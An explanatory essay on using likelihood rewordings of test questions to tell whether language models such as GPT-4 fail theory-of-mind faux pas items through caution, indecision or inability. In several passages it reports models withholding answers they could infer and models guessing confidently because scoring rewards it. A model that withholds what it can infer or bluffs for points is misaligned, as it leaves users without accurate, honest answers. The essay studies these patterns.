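# Likelihood questions as a test of caution and inability in language models

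## Why a cautious answer can look like a wrong one

A likelihood question asks which of two possibilities is more probable. It usually replaces a plain question about whether one of them is true. For example, "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" becomes "Is it more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know?" Researchers use the likelihood version to find out why a large language model failed the plain one. The method became known through *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), which compared people and models on tests of social reasoning. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did badly on one kind of story because it kept replying that the story didn't give enough information to decide. When the researchers asked which answer was more likely, it got every story right. They concluded that the model had been holding back an answer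 it could work out. The strength of that conclusion depends partly on how people mark tests.

### How a reply becomes a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Each item consists of a question, any text it depends on, and the answer that counts as right. A program can mark multiple-choice items by comparing a letter with the answer key, but free-text replies need a judge. In the 2024 study, five experimenters each coded all of one test and a fifth of another, and they agreed on over 95% of the shared portion before any discussion. Other projects use a second language model as the judge. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a typical arrangement, in which GPT-4o judged the replies and human annotations of 470 replies were used to check its judgments.

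Whoever does the marking, the result is usually a 1 or a 0, so the marker must decide how to score non-committal replies, such as "there is not enough information", that endorse neither option. Most benchmarks give them zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examined ten evaluations from popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little. Even WildBench's rubric seems to place "I don't know" below a fair answer with small fabrications, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). The same survey notes that MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two widely used multiple-choice exams, have no "I don't know" option.

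Under this scheme, a model with probability p of guessing right scores p points on average if it guesses and nothing if it abstains, so guessing raises its expected score whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

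There is still a decent reason to give "it is unclear" a score of zero, since a model could otherwise earn points by writing it under every item. Other schemes have their own drawbacks. The study of warm models left refusals out of most of its analyses, which avoids counting them as wrong but can flatter a model that answers only the items that are easy for it. Some evaluations subtract a point for each error and give abstentions zero, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. All of these schemes determine how a non-committal answer affects the score, but none helps explain why the model gave it.

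### The faux pas test

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe, want and feel. Psychologists have devised dozens of tests for it since the term appeared in 1978. In the best-known kind, the false belief task, a child has to say where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was out of the room. The faux pas test is harder. A faux pas here means a remark that unintentionally hurts or embarrasses the listener, typically because the speaker doesn't know or has forgotten some fact.

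Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published the test in 1999 with 20 short stories, ten containing a faux pas and ten controls without one. Typically developing children get better at it between the ages of 7 and 11. *Same or different?*, a later study of children with and without disabilities, recounts that children with Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism did significantly worse in the original research. Nine- to eleven-year-olds get about 8.2 of the ten faux pas stories right.

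One of the stories concerns curtains. Jill has moved into a new house and bought curtains on a shopping trip with her mother. She has only just hung them when her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will be getting new ones. Jill asks whether Lisa likes the rest of the bedroom. The reader then answers four questions:

1. Did anyone in the story say something they should not have said? (Yes.)
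2. What was it? (Lisa's remark about the curtains.)
3. A factual question that differs from story to story and checks whether the reader has followed the events. In another story Richard tells James that he never liked a toy aeroplane, forgetting that James gave it to him, and the question is what James gave Richard for his birthday.
4. Did Lisa know the curtains were new? (No.)

The fourth question matters most, and the story never states its answer, so a reader has to infer it from what they know about people. Best friends do not normally insult something one of them has just chosen. Hoping that Jill will get new curtains is natural if the old ones came with the house, but odd if she bought them last week. Lisa could have known the curtains were new and been cruel on purpose, but that is less likely. Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux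 Pas Tests?*, state that the expected "no" in the toy aeroplane story rests on an assumption of good intentions. The answer key therefore records as fact something that a reader can only conclude is probable, and one can reasonably ask whether "unclear" is the better answer.

Under the original rules, a child must answer all four questions correctly to earn the point for a story. Strachan and colleagues counted only the fourth, giving 1 point for "no" and 0 for anything else. They had noticed that some human participants answered "no" to the opening question because they did not want to blame a character who had merely forgotten something. That answer was therefore weak evidence of whether they had understood the speaker's state of mind.

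GPT-4 typically replied that it was unclear from the story whether Lisa knew. Under this rule, that reply scores the same as "yes, she knew", which the GPT models answered in only two of 349 responses. Both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 did identify that the remark would hurt Jill. The group also tried a more lenient coding, which gave credit to replies that mentioned the right explanation without endorsing it, and they report that the faux pas results were robust to the choice of coding.

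### Three routes to "it is unclear"

Strachan and colleagues set out three explanations for the non-committal answers, and the curtains story shows how they differ.

Inability means that the model cannot work out the right answer from the item. It may process every sentence about Jill and Lisa and still fail to apply the norm that friends do not insult each other's new purchases. Without that norm, nothing in the text indicates what Lisa knew, and the model correctly answers that the text does not contain this information. The 2024 study calls this failure of inference.

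Indecision means that the model produces the right answer as one possibility without ranking it above the others. For example, it might conclude that Lisa either did not know or knew and was being blunt. The study names this hypothesis after Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical example that starves because it cannot choose between two equally attractive bales of hay.

Caution means that the model does rank "Lisa did not know" as the likeliest explanation and withholds it anyway. The study's term is hyperconservatism.

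A model in any of these conditions can write the same sentence, and a marker sees only that sentence. Longer replies are only of limited help in telling the conditions apart. The GPT models sometimes mentioned, as one hypothesis among several, that the speaker might not have known. Strachan and colleagues count this as partial support for indecision, but a cautious model could also list those hypotheses. A model's condition may also vary between stories. It might be cautious about the story with the curtains and unable to work out the one about the aeroplane.

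Shapira and colleagues had found a similar pattern a year earlier. They gave 20 stories to a range of models and asked the opening question, whether someone had said something they should not have said. ChatGPT's replies contained the correct answer for 18 of the 20 stories. The researchers rated all 20 of its replies as equivocal, and none of the replies from the other five models in that comparison. They took the 18 replies as a warning about the ELIZA effect, the tendency of readers to credit a machine with understanding because its text sounds intelligent. When a reply argues persuasively for both the right and the wrong answer, the reader can pick out the right one and credit the model with it. The 18 replies could also be a sign that ChatGPT was able to answer the question but hedged.

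Psychologists already distinguish competence from performance. Competence is a system's capacity to meet the standard of a task under ideal conditions, and performance is how closely its actual behaviour meets that standard. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who cheats, and so performs well without competence, and a student who knows the material but panics, and so performs badly despite having competence. A cautious GPT-4 would be like the second student, though not because of panic, while an incapable one would simply lack competence. Indecision is harder to classify, because the model can generate the right explanation but cannot weigh it, and the test arguably requires both.

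*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* also criticizes researchers for applying the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, doubting the models' successes but taking their failures at face value. That seems fair, but it doesn't justify doubting the failures and taking the successes at face value instead.

### Where caution might come from

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to make it a usable assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare or rate the model's replies, and training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. Part of this later training aims to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or made up.

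Strachan and colleagues suggest that such measures made GPT-4 more cautious about committing to an answer. Passing the faux pas test requires accepting an explanation without full evidence, and a model trained to avoid unsupported claims might treat "Lisa did not know" as one. This would also help explain why GPT-4 did well on the hinting test, where the reader works out what an indirect remark is asking for. That also requires speculation, but the answer is open-ended rather than yes or no. Strachan made a similar suggestion in an interview with IEEE Spectrum.

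This explanation is a conjecture that the study did not test. GPT-4 is a closed model, so the group could not compare versions with and without the training in question.

Later work makes the mechanism at least plausible. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were rewarded during training for saying "I don't know", and the size of the reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and invented answers. Instructions in the prompt can also make a model too cautious. In a small test described in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), such instructions alone led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abstain on 10% of answerable items. Strachan's group typed its stories into the ChatGPT website, so instructions that OpenAI had placed before the conversation could have contributed.

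Developers may also push models toward guessing, because they choose between versions of a model partly by accuracy, which guessing can raise. Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. When an error lost as many points as three or nine correct answers earned, all four models in their ordinary mode scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. This does not refute the conjecture about GPT-4, because recalling obscure facts is a different task from reading a story about curtains. But it is a reason not to assume that a chat model that hedges must have been trained to be too cautious.

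### What a misreading costs

Faux pas was the only one of the five tests in the 2024 study on which GPT-4 scored below the human sample. If GPT-4 was being cautious, then anyone who takes that score to mean it cannot work out what the person who made the faux pas did not know is underestimating it. A developer might spend effort teaching an inference that the model already makes. Anyone worried that models with a good grasp of other minds could be used to deceive or manipulate people, a possibility IEEE Spectrum raises, would be falsely reassured by the low score.

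Attributing the score to caution carries the opposite risk. If the model was unable or undecided, this explanation overstates its ability, and a user who relies on it to notice a blunder or an unintended insult will be let down. Caution is also too easy an explanation, because it can be offered for every non-committal answer any model gives. The problem remains with better models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models now match people on many theory-of-mind tests but still make mistakes after simple changes to the format. Its candidate explanations for a related gap include that the model lacks the capacity and that it has the capacity but does not use it unprompted.

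*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sensibly argues that a single failure rarely rules out an ability if something else explains the failure better than a lack of that ability. Its example is a model that makes mistakes about the letters in "strawberry". Models receive text in chunks that may span several letters, so the failure is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning, and anyone can check how a given model splits the word. There is no such ready-made check for caution, so the evidence for it has to come from giving the model the item again in a form that no longer requires it to commit to an answer.

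## Asking which is more likely: the faux pas experiment

To find out whether GPT-4 was withholding an answer, Strachan and colleagues changed one question per story and left the rest of the faux pas test as it was. The same change works on many other benchmark items. It takes four steps:

1. Find the proposition that decides the mark. In the curtains story this is "Lisa knew the curtains were new", which the answer key counts as false.
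2. Name its rival. For a yes-or-no question the rival is the negation, "Lisa did not know the curtains were new".
3. Ask which of the two is more likely. The story, the other questions and the instructions stay the same, so that any change in the answers comes from the new wording.
4. Decide, before reading any replies, how to mark one that still declines to choose.

### Recasting a yes-or-no item

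In the toy aeroplane story, the plain question was "Did Richard remember James had given him the toy aeroplane for his birthday?" The new question was whether it was more likely that Richard remembered or did not remember. Answering it correctly doesn't require stating as fact that Richard forgot, only judging that forgetting better explains what he said. "The story doesn't say" was a defensible reply to the plain question, but it doesn't answer the new one, because a story can leave something unstated and still make one possibility much more likely.

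The first step goes wrong if the proposition is vague about time. In one of the original stories, Emma wants to win a story competition, and the school announces Alice as the winner while Emma is away. The next day Alice says she is sorry about Emma's story. Emma asks what she means, and Alice replies, "Oh nothing." The test question is whether Alice realized that Emma hadn't heard the results. She hadn't when she offered her sympathy, but she had a moment later. Both people and models sometimes answered yes for that reason, and Strachan and colleagues accepted that answer for this item only. Recasting the question as "is it more likely that Alice realized or didn't realize?" leaves the same ambiguity. The proposition has to be fixed before it is recast, for example by adding "when she spoke".

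The fourth step matters because some replies may still say that the answer is unclear. If these scored zero, a very cautious model and an incapable one would again get the same score. Strachan and colleagues used a follow-up prompt after such replies. A right answer without help earned 2 points, a right answer after the prompt earned 1, and a reply that was still wrong earned 0. They then rescaled the points to run from 0 to 1, like the plain scores. In a later control experiment with three variants of each story, they recorded "unsure" as a separate answer. That seems more informative, because readers can see how often a model declined and judge for themselves.

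### Recasting an explanation item

Explanation items, which ask why a character said or did something, need different treatment because there is no single alternative to "he forgot". Richard might have remembered the present and wanted to hurt James, or he might have been joking. The simplest rewording is an open question, "What is the most likely explanation for why he said it?" To be marked correct, a reply must include the right explanation and rank it above any others it mentions. A reply that lists three possibilities without ranking them would fail and look indecisive.

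This version is harder for the model than the yes-or-no comparison, which supplies both candidate answers. Here the model must produce the right answer itself, so it can't succeed by picking one of two options at random. Marking is also harder, because someone has to judge whether a loosely worded explanation matches the answer key and whether the reply ranks it first.

Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024) used an Italian adaptation of the strange stories test in *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* The test asks whether a character's statement was true and why the character made it. GPT-4 answered all 13 stories correctly, but GPT-3.5 did not. In one story, Ms Rossi tells a boy called Giuseppe that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes them. GPT-3.5 recognized an attempt at persuasion but replied that it could not determine whether the statement was true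 without more details. The researchers marked this as a failure, and 47% of the autistic participants failed the same story. The researchers suggested that GPT-3.5, like those participants, may have been unable to integrate the information in the story. That may be right, but they could have checked by asking whether it was more likely that Ms Rossi meant what she said or that she said it to find the kittens a home. Without that question, caution remains a possible explanation for the error.

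### The plain test in 2023

Strachan and colleagues put the plain faux pas questions to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in April 2023, and 51 people answered them online that summer. In October and November, in response to peer review, the group added LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta whose weights anyone can download. One referee had worried that nobody could repeat an analysis of a closed model that kept changing, according to *Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour's published record of the exchange with the referees.

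Each model took the test 15 times, each time in a single chat. The test had 15 stories, the ten originals followed by five new ones written to the same pattern. The researchers added the new stories to check whether the models were merely reproducing test material from their training data, and GPT-4 did about equally well on both sets. The work was slow because OpenAI allowed GPT-4 users only 25 messages every three hours. One experimenter ran all of GPT-4's tests, and four others shared GPT-3.5's.

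Within a chat, a model could draw on the earlier stories and its answers to them, so a model that hedged on the first story might repeat that hedge on the rest. GPT-4's scores showed no effect of story position. GPT-3.5 did worse on later stories, so Strachan and colleagues ran it through 12 more sessions with the stories in random order. The trend disappeared, which suggests that the later stories were harder for it.

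Both GPT models scored well below the human sample, by an estimated 0.40 for GPT-4 and 0.80 for GPT-3.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on every story but one, while GPT-4 was perfect on a few stories and poor on others. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026), a later faux pas study, gives the scores as 60% for GPT-4 and around 90% for people. That gap is slightly smaller, presumably because the study summarizes the sessions differently. LLaMA2-70B, the largest of the Meta models, scored above the people, though the control experiment later cast doubt on that result.

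The ranking stayed the same when Strachan and colleagues applied the original four-question rule instead of counting only the fourth question. Human scores fell, but people still outscored GPT-4 by an estimated 0.27 and GPT-3.5 by 0.67.

Only two of the 349 responses indicated that the speaker knew. Strachan and colleagues do not explain which responses make up the 349, but the two GPT models gave 450 answers in total (15 stories in 15 sessions each), so 349 is probably the number of answers that earned no mark. A model that had misread the stories would presumably have answered "yes, she knew" far more often.

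People did not find every story clear either. The first version of the manuscript used a different example, in which Uncle Tom says something tactless about apple pie. One referee sided with GPT-4, arguing that Tom might have known it was an apple pie and assumed that his hosts remembered he disliked it. The referee knew someone who had experienced this with a banana cake, and called it "highly questionable" to penalize a non-committal answer. In their reply, which Nature Human Behaviour published with the reviews, the researchers reported that only 78% of people had given the expected answer to that story, the second-lowest figure for any item. They changed the example to the curtains story, for which 92% had given the expected answer.

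The referee's point about the pie story is fair. More than a fifth of people disagreed with the answer key on that story, so "it is unclear" is a reasonable answer, and some of the marks GPT-4 lost may reflect the item more than the model. But this can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 also gave a non-committal answer to the curtains story, on which people were nearly unanimous.

### What each hypothesis predicted

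Caution, indecision and inability should produce different answers to the likelihood question. A cautious model has no reason to withhold an answer when asked only which possibility is more likely, so it should answer correctly. An undecided model should offer several explanations as equally plausible. An incapable model, according to Strachan and colleagues, should fail to generate the right answer even as one plausible explanation.

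The prediction for inability is weaker than it looks, because the likelihood question supplies the right answer as one of its two options, "knew" and "didn't know". A model that can't work out what Lisa knew could still pick "didn't know", by chance or from a bias toward that answer, and be marked correct. The comparison is better at telling caution from indecision, because an undecided model can say so by calling the two options equally likely.

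The follow-up prompt was the only part of the test that required a model to produce an explanation itself. In the aeroplane story, it asked for the most likely explanation for why Richard said what he shouldn't have. Strachan and colleagues used it only if the model had answered the opening question by agreeing that someone had said something they shouldn't have, and had answered the likelihood question wrongly or not at all. The first condition makes sense because the prompt implies that Richard made a mistake, which would give this away to a model that hadn't identified the mistake.

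The second condition makes the procedure lopsided, because wrong answers got another chance while right answers kept full marks whatever the reasoning behind them. The researchers argued that a right answer shows which option the model rates most likely, while a wrong or missing answer does not. Their argument holds if the test is only meant to show which option the model picks, but not if it is meant to show whether the model picked it because of the story.

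### Results of the likelihood question

In April and May 2023, the group asked both GPT models the likelihood questions, again in 15 sessions of 15 stories each. GPT-4 always answered that the speaker probably didn't know, and never needed the follow-up prompt. GPT-3.5 needed it on about 3% of items and failed to recognize the faux pas on about 9%. If those percentages are of its 225 answers, that is roughly seven prompted answers and twenty failures.

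Changing a few words in the question changed GPT-4's answers strikingly. The model had given non-committal answers to the same stories only weeks before, so missing knowledge about curtains or birthday presents can't explain those answers. Strachan and colleagues took the results as evidence of caution in GPT-4 and, to a lesser extent, in GPT-3.5. The results are strong evidence against indecision in GPT-4, because it never replied that neither possibility was likelier, although it readily gave that kind of reply in the control experiment when a story offered no clue.

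GPT-3.5's result is harder to explain by caution. Its score rose from almost nothing to around 90%, a larger absolute gain than GPT-4's. If caution explains the low initial score, GPT-3.5 could answer nearly all of these stories but held back nearly every time, even though it was weaker on most of the other tests. That is possible, but a model that leans towards "didn't know" whatever it reads would show the same jump, because that was the right answer to all 15 stories.

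One referee also doubted the hypothesis itself. In the review that Nature Human Behaviour published, the referee wrote that a model that refuses to go beyond incomplete information should fail every test of indirect language. Yet GPT-4 was very good at hints. The published article's distinction between open-ended and yes-or-no answers could explain this, but the study included no direct test of it. Such a test would require asking about the same story in both ways and checking whether the hedging disappears when the answer is open-ended. The follow-up prompt was open-ended in this sense, but GPT-4 never received it.

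### Giving credit for any mention of the right answer

To check whether strict marking explained GPT-4's low plain scores, Strachan and colleagues used their more lenient coding, which accepted the right answer with a "might" attached. The scores barely changed, so most of the non-committal replies did not name the right answer even as one option. In them, GPT-4 said only that the story did not make clear whether the speaker knew.

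This result weakens the indecision hypothesis, which predicts many replies that set out both possibilities. But the replies to the plain question also contain little evidence of caution. A person who is cautious about saying that Lisa didn't know will often say "probably not" or "I doubt it". GPT-4 could have done the same without overstating anything, but it mostly didn't. If GPT-4 ranked the two possibilities when it answered the plain question, its replies rarely showed it, and the evidence for such a ranking comes almost entirely from the likelihood question.

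### The reasons the models gave

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often added a reason to their answers without being asked. While marking the likelihood test, the experimenters noticed that some correct answers came with poor reasons, and Strachan and colleagues sorted the correct answers into four types:

| Type | What the reply contained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | An inference that goes beyond the story, often about what would have happened otherwise | Had Alice realized that Emma hadn't heard, she would have been more careful not to give away the result |
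| Event explanation | An adequate reason taken from events in the story | Becky did not know that Simon was sick, because she arrived after the class heard the news |
| No explanation | The right answer alone, or with details that don't support it | Richard probably didn't remember, as his comment suggests that he did not appreciate the gift |
| Circular explanation | A reason that assumes the conclusion | Lisa did not know the curtains were new, because she spoke without realizing that Jill had just bought them |

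Both models rarely gave full explanations. They more often restated events from the story, and the most frequent kind of elaboration was circular.

Some of these replies are worse than others. Becky hadn't heard about Simon because she arrived late, so a reply that repeats this contains the relevant fact. The reply about Richard is worse than it first appears, because disliking a present is no sign of having forgotten who gave it. A person who remembered and wanted to be unkind would have made the same remark. The reply about Lisa gives no reason.

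The analysis was exploratory, since the experimenters drew up the categories after seeing the replies. They also didn't ask the models to justify correct answers, and the models might have given better reasons if asked. Still, under the caution hypothesis, GPT-4 inferred what Lisa probably knew from friendship and good manners, and the replies seldom stated that inference. A circular reason isn't evidence that the model made the inference, though it doesn't show that the answer was a guess.

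### Later studies of faux pas

All of these results concern models from 2023, which are now several generations old. In 2026, Holl-Etten's group published the later study closest to the likelihood experiment, but they had collected the data in November 2023 from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used the adult version of the faux pas test in English and German, with six scored questions per story and ten runs in each language.

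In one of the stories, Helen's husband is planning a surprise party for her. The day before, her friend Sarah spills coffee on a new dress and exclaims that she was going to wear it to Helen's party. The questions include whether Sarah remembered that the party was a surprise, which calls for a yes or no, and why she said what she did, which calls for an explanation.

In pilot tests the models rambled and listed several possibilities, so Holl-Etten and colleagues told them to decide on a single most likely answer. This is close to recasting an explanation item, except that the instruction applied throughout and was not part of the question. GPT-4 then scored 92% in both English and German, compared with 95% for adults in an earlier study. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 84% in English and 80% in German.

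These scores fit the caution hypothesis, but they are weak evidence for it. Besides the instruction, the experiment differed from the 2024 one in its stories, number of questions and marking rules. The researchers also used a later version of GPT-4 and told the models to put themselves in the characters' shoes. They list several of these differences as possible reasons for the higher score. Apart from the pilot tests, they did not run the models without the instruction for comparison.

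The raters separately recorded whether each answer expressed uncertainty, for example with "maybe". The share that did ranged from 30% (GPT-3.5 Turbo in English) to 42% (GPT-4 in German), compared with about 6% of people's answers in a different story test. GPT-4 often hedged even when it had been told to choose and mostly chose correctly. A hedged reply can still contain a ranking, which is lost if markers treat every "maybe" as a refusal to answer.

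Later papers do not always report the result of the likelihood test. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes the 2024 study as showing that GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on most tasks but did significantly worse on faux pas. Holl-Etten and colleagues describe GPT-4's typical error on faux pas as a failure to infer whether the speaker was aware of the offence, a reading that Strachan's group rejected. Further on, they do allow that the model's "hyperconservative" approach could have contributed to its lower score.

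There is much less evidence on newer models. *ToMBench* (2024), a collection of eight theory-of-mind tasks, reports relatively high accuracy on its faux pas recognition task, but the models it tested are also from the GPT-4 generation. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark built around explicit descriptions of characters' beliefs, covers GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 scores from about 73 to 91, depending on the measure, on what appears to be the benchmark's faux pas category. These totals do not show how many of the misses were non-committal answers.

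Two other recent papers are relevant but don't settle the question. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports almost perfect results for recent models on the strange stories. Claude, Anthropic's model, did about as well with its extended reasoning switched off as with it on. But in 2023 GPT-4 did better than people on the strange stories while failing the plain faux pas question, so success on one test doesn't show that a model would succeed on the other. In *Large language models for autism*, Poglitsch, Reiss and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to score 21 people's answers to faux pas stories, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of four human experts. The model was marking answers against written criteria, which is a different task from working out what Lisa knew.

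No known study reports how often a model from 2025 or 2026 answers the plain faux pas question with "it is unclear", and no other group is known to have repeated the likelihood question with old or new models. Holl-Etten and colleagues also note that improvements in GPT-5 have not yet been systematically evaluated. It is therefore unknown whether the behaviour that prompted the experiment still exists.

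Finding out would take little work. Fifteen stories, two wordings and 15 sessions come to 450 replies per model, and software can now send the questions that an experimenter once had to type in batches of 25. A useful repeat would need new stories, because Strachan and colleagues put the old ones in a public repository with the models' replies and the code assigned to each reply, so a newer model may have been trained on the answers. It would also need a sample of people to confirm the expected answers, and both wordings would have to be tested on the same version of the model.

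## Response bias and the need for items with opposite answers

The speaker lacks the crucial piece of knowledge in all 15 faux pas stories, so a model that always picks "didn't know" would match GPT-4's perfect score on the likelihood question without reading the stories. This tendency to favor one answer regardless of an item's content is called response bias.

The five new stories don't help, and Strachan and colleagues concede that new stories are a weak safeguard in a test with such a regular structure. They also left out the 1999 test's control stories, which contain no faux pas.

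The results for LLaMA2-70B showed the problem clearly. On the plain question, it got every story right in 14 of its 15 sessions and beat the human sample. Yet it scored below people on irony, hints and the strange stories, and was the weakest of the three models overall. Either it was good at recognizing social blunders but not at the other tasks, or it was reaching the right answers in some other way.

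### The objection in peer review

A referee had raised the possibility of bias before the group tested LLaMA2. According to Nature Human Behaviour's published reviews, the referee thought the right answer in the faux pas test was always "yes", so a model biased towards "yes" would pass. As a check, the referee asked GPT-4 the opening question, whether someone in the story had said something they shouldn't have, 15 times without a story, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The model nearly always answered "yes", as it did when asked "is it more likely that Joe knew that Mike was in the cubicles?", again without a story.

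The researchers replied that the score depended only on the final question, where the right answer to the plain wording was "no". A bias towards "yes" would therefore have made the GPT models wrongly answer "yes", which they almost never did. The researchers added that the question about Joe rested on a misprint, because a figure in the manuscript had cut the likelihood question short. The full version asks whether the person "knew or did not know", so "yes" is not a sensible reply.

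Both answers are correct. The referee's own example also counts against the referee's point, because Joe did not know that Mike was there, so "yes" would have been marked wrong. A model that must answer "yes" or "no" about a missing story may behave differently when it has a story to read.

The referee had found a real weakness in a test where the right answer never changes, and the researchers accepted this. They described a more serious version of the problem, a "did-not-know bias", which could explain the GPT models' high scores on the likelihood question and LLaMA2-70B's high scores on both wordings. They ran a new experiment, the belief likelihood test, to check for this bias.

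The referee still opposed publication after seeing the results, partly because the study relied on well-known tests. The referee wrote that a machine trained on 10,000 copies of one multiplication can print the answer without multiplying. That is a good argument against giving much weight to the classic stories, but it is weaker against the new experiment, for which the group wrote every story from scratch.

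### Three versions of each story

Strachan and colleagues wrote six stories and gave each one three endings. In one story, Michael was an awkward teenager who spent his time alone writing poetry, and he has since become confident and sociable. At a school reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. The versions differ only in what she says to him over drinks:

- **Faux pas:** she describes a super awkward boy from her English class who wrote poetry, and hopes he isn't there tonight.
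- **Neutral:** she asks where the bar is.
- **Knowledge implied:** she asks whether he still writes poetry.

All three versions have the same question, which is whether it is more likely that Amanda knew she was talking to the boy from her class or that she didn't. A model with a fixed bias should give the same mix of answers to all three. A model that takes the remark into account should answer "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, and "knew" more often when the remark implies that she knew.

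Each model answered each of the 18 items 15 times, giving 270 replies per model and 90 per version. The researchers presented each item in a separate chat so that seeing one version could not affect the answer to another. They also recruited 900 people, who each answered one item. They coded "didn't know" as −1, "knew" as +1 and any reply that favoured neither as 0, then averaged the codes to show which way the answers leaned. For the statistical tests, they used the counts of the three answers.

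The table gives the main results. The chi-square statistic measures how much two sets of counts differ, and a larger value means a bigger difference for samples of the same size. The last column shows how often the respondent answered the opening question by saying that someone had made an inappropriate remark.

| | Faux pas against neutral | Knowledge implied against neutral | Unsure replies (faux pas, neutral, knowledge implied) | Reported an inappropriate remark (same order) |
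|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.2 | 143 | 11 of 303, 28 of 303, 0 of 298 | 84%, 19%, 30% |
| GPT-4 | 109 | 18.1 | 6, 42 and 17 of 90 | 100%, 15%, 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.4 | 21.5 | none | 100%, 71%, 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 20.2 | 1.8 (not significant) | none | 100%, 100%, 100% |

(The human replies add up to 904 rather than 900, a small discrepancy that the article doesn't explain.)

People changed their answers in both expected directions, which suggests that the stories work as intended. GPT-4 did too, which a fixed bias towards "didn't know" can't explain, because it would have affected all three versions equally. GPT-4 chose an option in 48 of its neutral replies, and the size of its first chi-square implies that most of these were "knew", so any bias it had on these stories was not towards "didn't know".

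GPT-4 gave an unsure reply in 47% of neutral cases, compared with 9% for people. An unsure reply is reasonable when Amanda only asks for directions to the bar. But GPT-4 was also unsure in 17 of the 90 cases where the remark implied knowledge, and no human was, so the likelihood wording had not removed all of its reluctance to choose. It was unsure six times even on the new faux pas versions, although it had never been unsure in the first likelihood experiment about six months earlier.

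Those unsure replies also affect how to read GPT-4's second result. A chi-square is the sum of contributions from each answer category, and the fall in unsure replies from 42 to 17 contributes 10.6 of the 18.1. More than half of the difference between the neutral and knowledge-implied versions therefore comes from GPT-4 giving a definite answer more often. The result is still evidence that GPT-4 responded to the remark, but it is weaker evidence that its answers moved from "didn't know" to "knew".

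GPT-3.5 also changed its answers in both directions, but less strongly than GPT-4 on the faux pas items. It always chose one of the two options, even when nothing in the story favoured either. This fits poorly with the idea that GPT-3.5 was also cautious, though its caution may have applied only to the plain question, where its score had been close to zero.

LLaMA2-70B distinguished the faux pas versions from the neutral ones, but not the neutral ones from those that implied knowledge. Strachan and colleagues concluded that the model's near-perfect score on the plain test might be illusory, possibly because of a bias towards attributing ignorance. The score does seem illusory, but a fixed bias can't be the whole explanation, because the faux pas remark changed the model's answers. The model may have used a crude rule such as "if someone says something unkind, they didn't know". That rule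 would give the right answer to every story in the plain test. It would also produce the pattern in the control, because only the faux pas remarks disparage anything.

On the opening question, LLaMA2-70B reported an inappropriate remark in every story, including those where someone merely mentioned a broken alarm clock, and GPT-3.5 usually did the same. GPT-4's figures were close to those for people. So two of the three models showed the bias the referee suspected, though on a question that didn't count towards the score. The wording may have encouraged it, because the next question in the same message was "What did they say that they should not have said?"

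### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes the difference between a biased model and a discriminating one more exactly. Psychologists use it for tasks such as deciding whether a faint tone is present in noise. It assumes that the respondent gets some amount of evidence from each item, expressed as a single number, and answers "yes" whenever that number passes a threshold. The evidence varies from item to item, and its values form two overlapping bell curves, one for items with the tone and one for items without it.

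Two quantities then describe the respondent. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A respondent with poor hearing has a low d′, while one who hears well but reports a tone only when completely sure has a high d′ and a high criterion.

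Researchers can calculate both from two percentages. For the likelihood question, call it a hit when a model answers "didn't know" to a faux pas story, and a false alarm when it gives that answer to a story that implies knowledge. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The value of c is positive when the model is biased against answering "didn't know" and negative when it is biased towards that answer.

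The faux pas test cannot measure d′, which depends on both H and F. Every story in the test contains a faux pas, so it yields only H. A model with a hit rate of 98% could have a false-alarm rate of 2%, which gives a d′ of about 4, or a false-alarm rate of 98%, which gives a d′ of 0. Adding more faux pas stories would make the estimate of H more precise but would not measure F.

Perfect scores cause a smaller problem, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual fix is a log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to models' refusals, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm.

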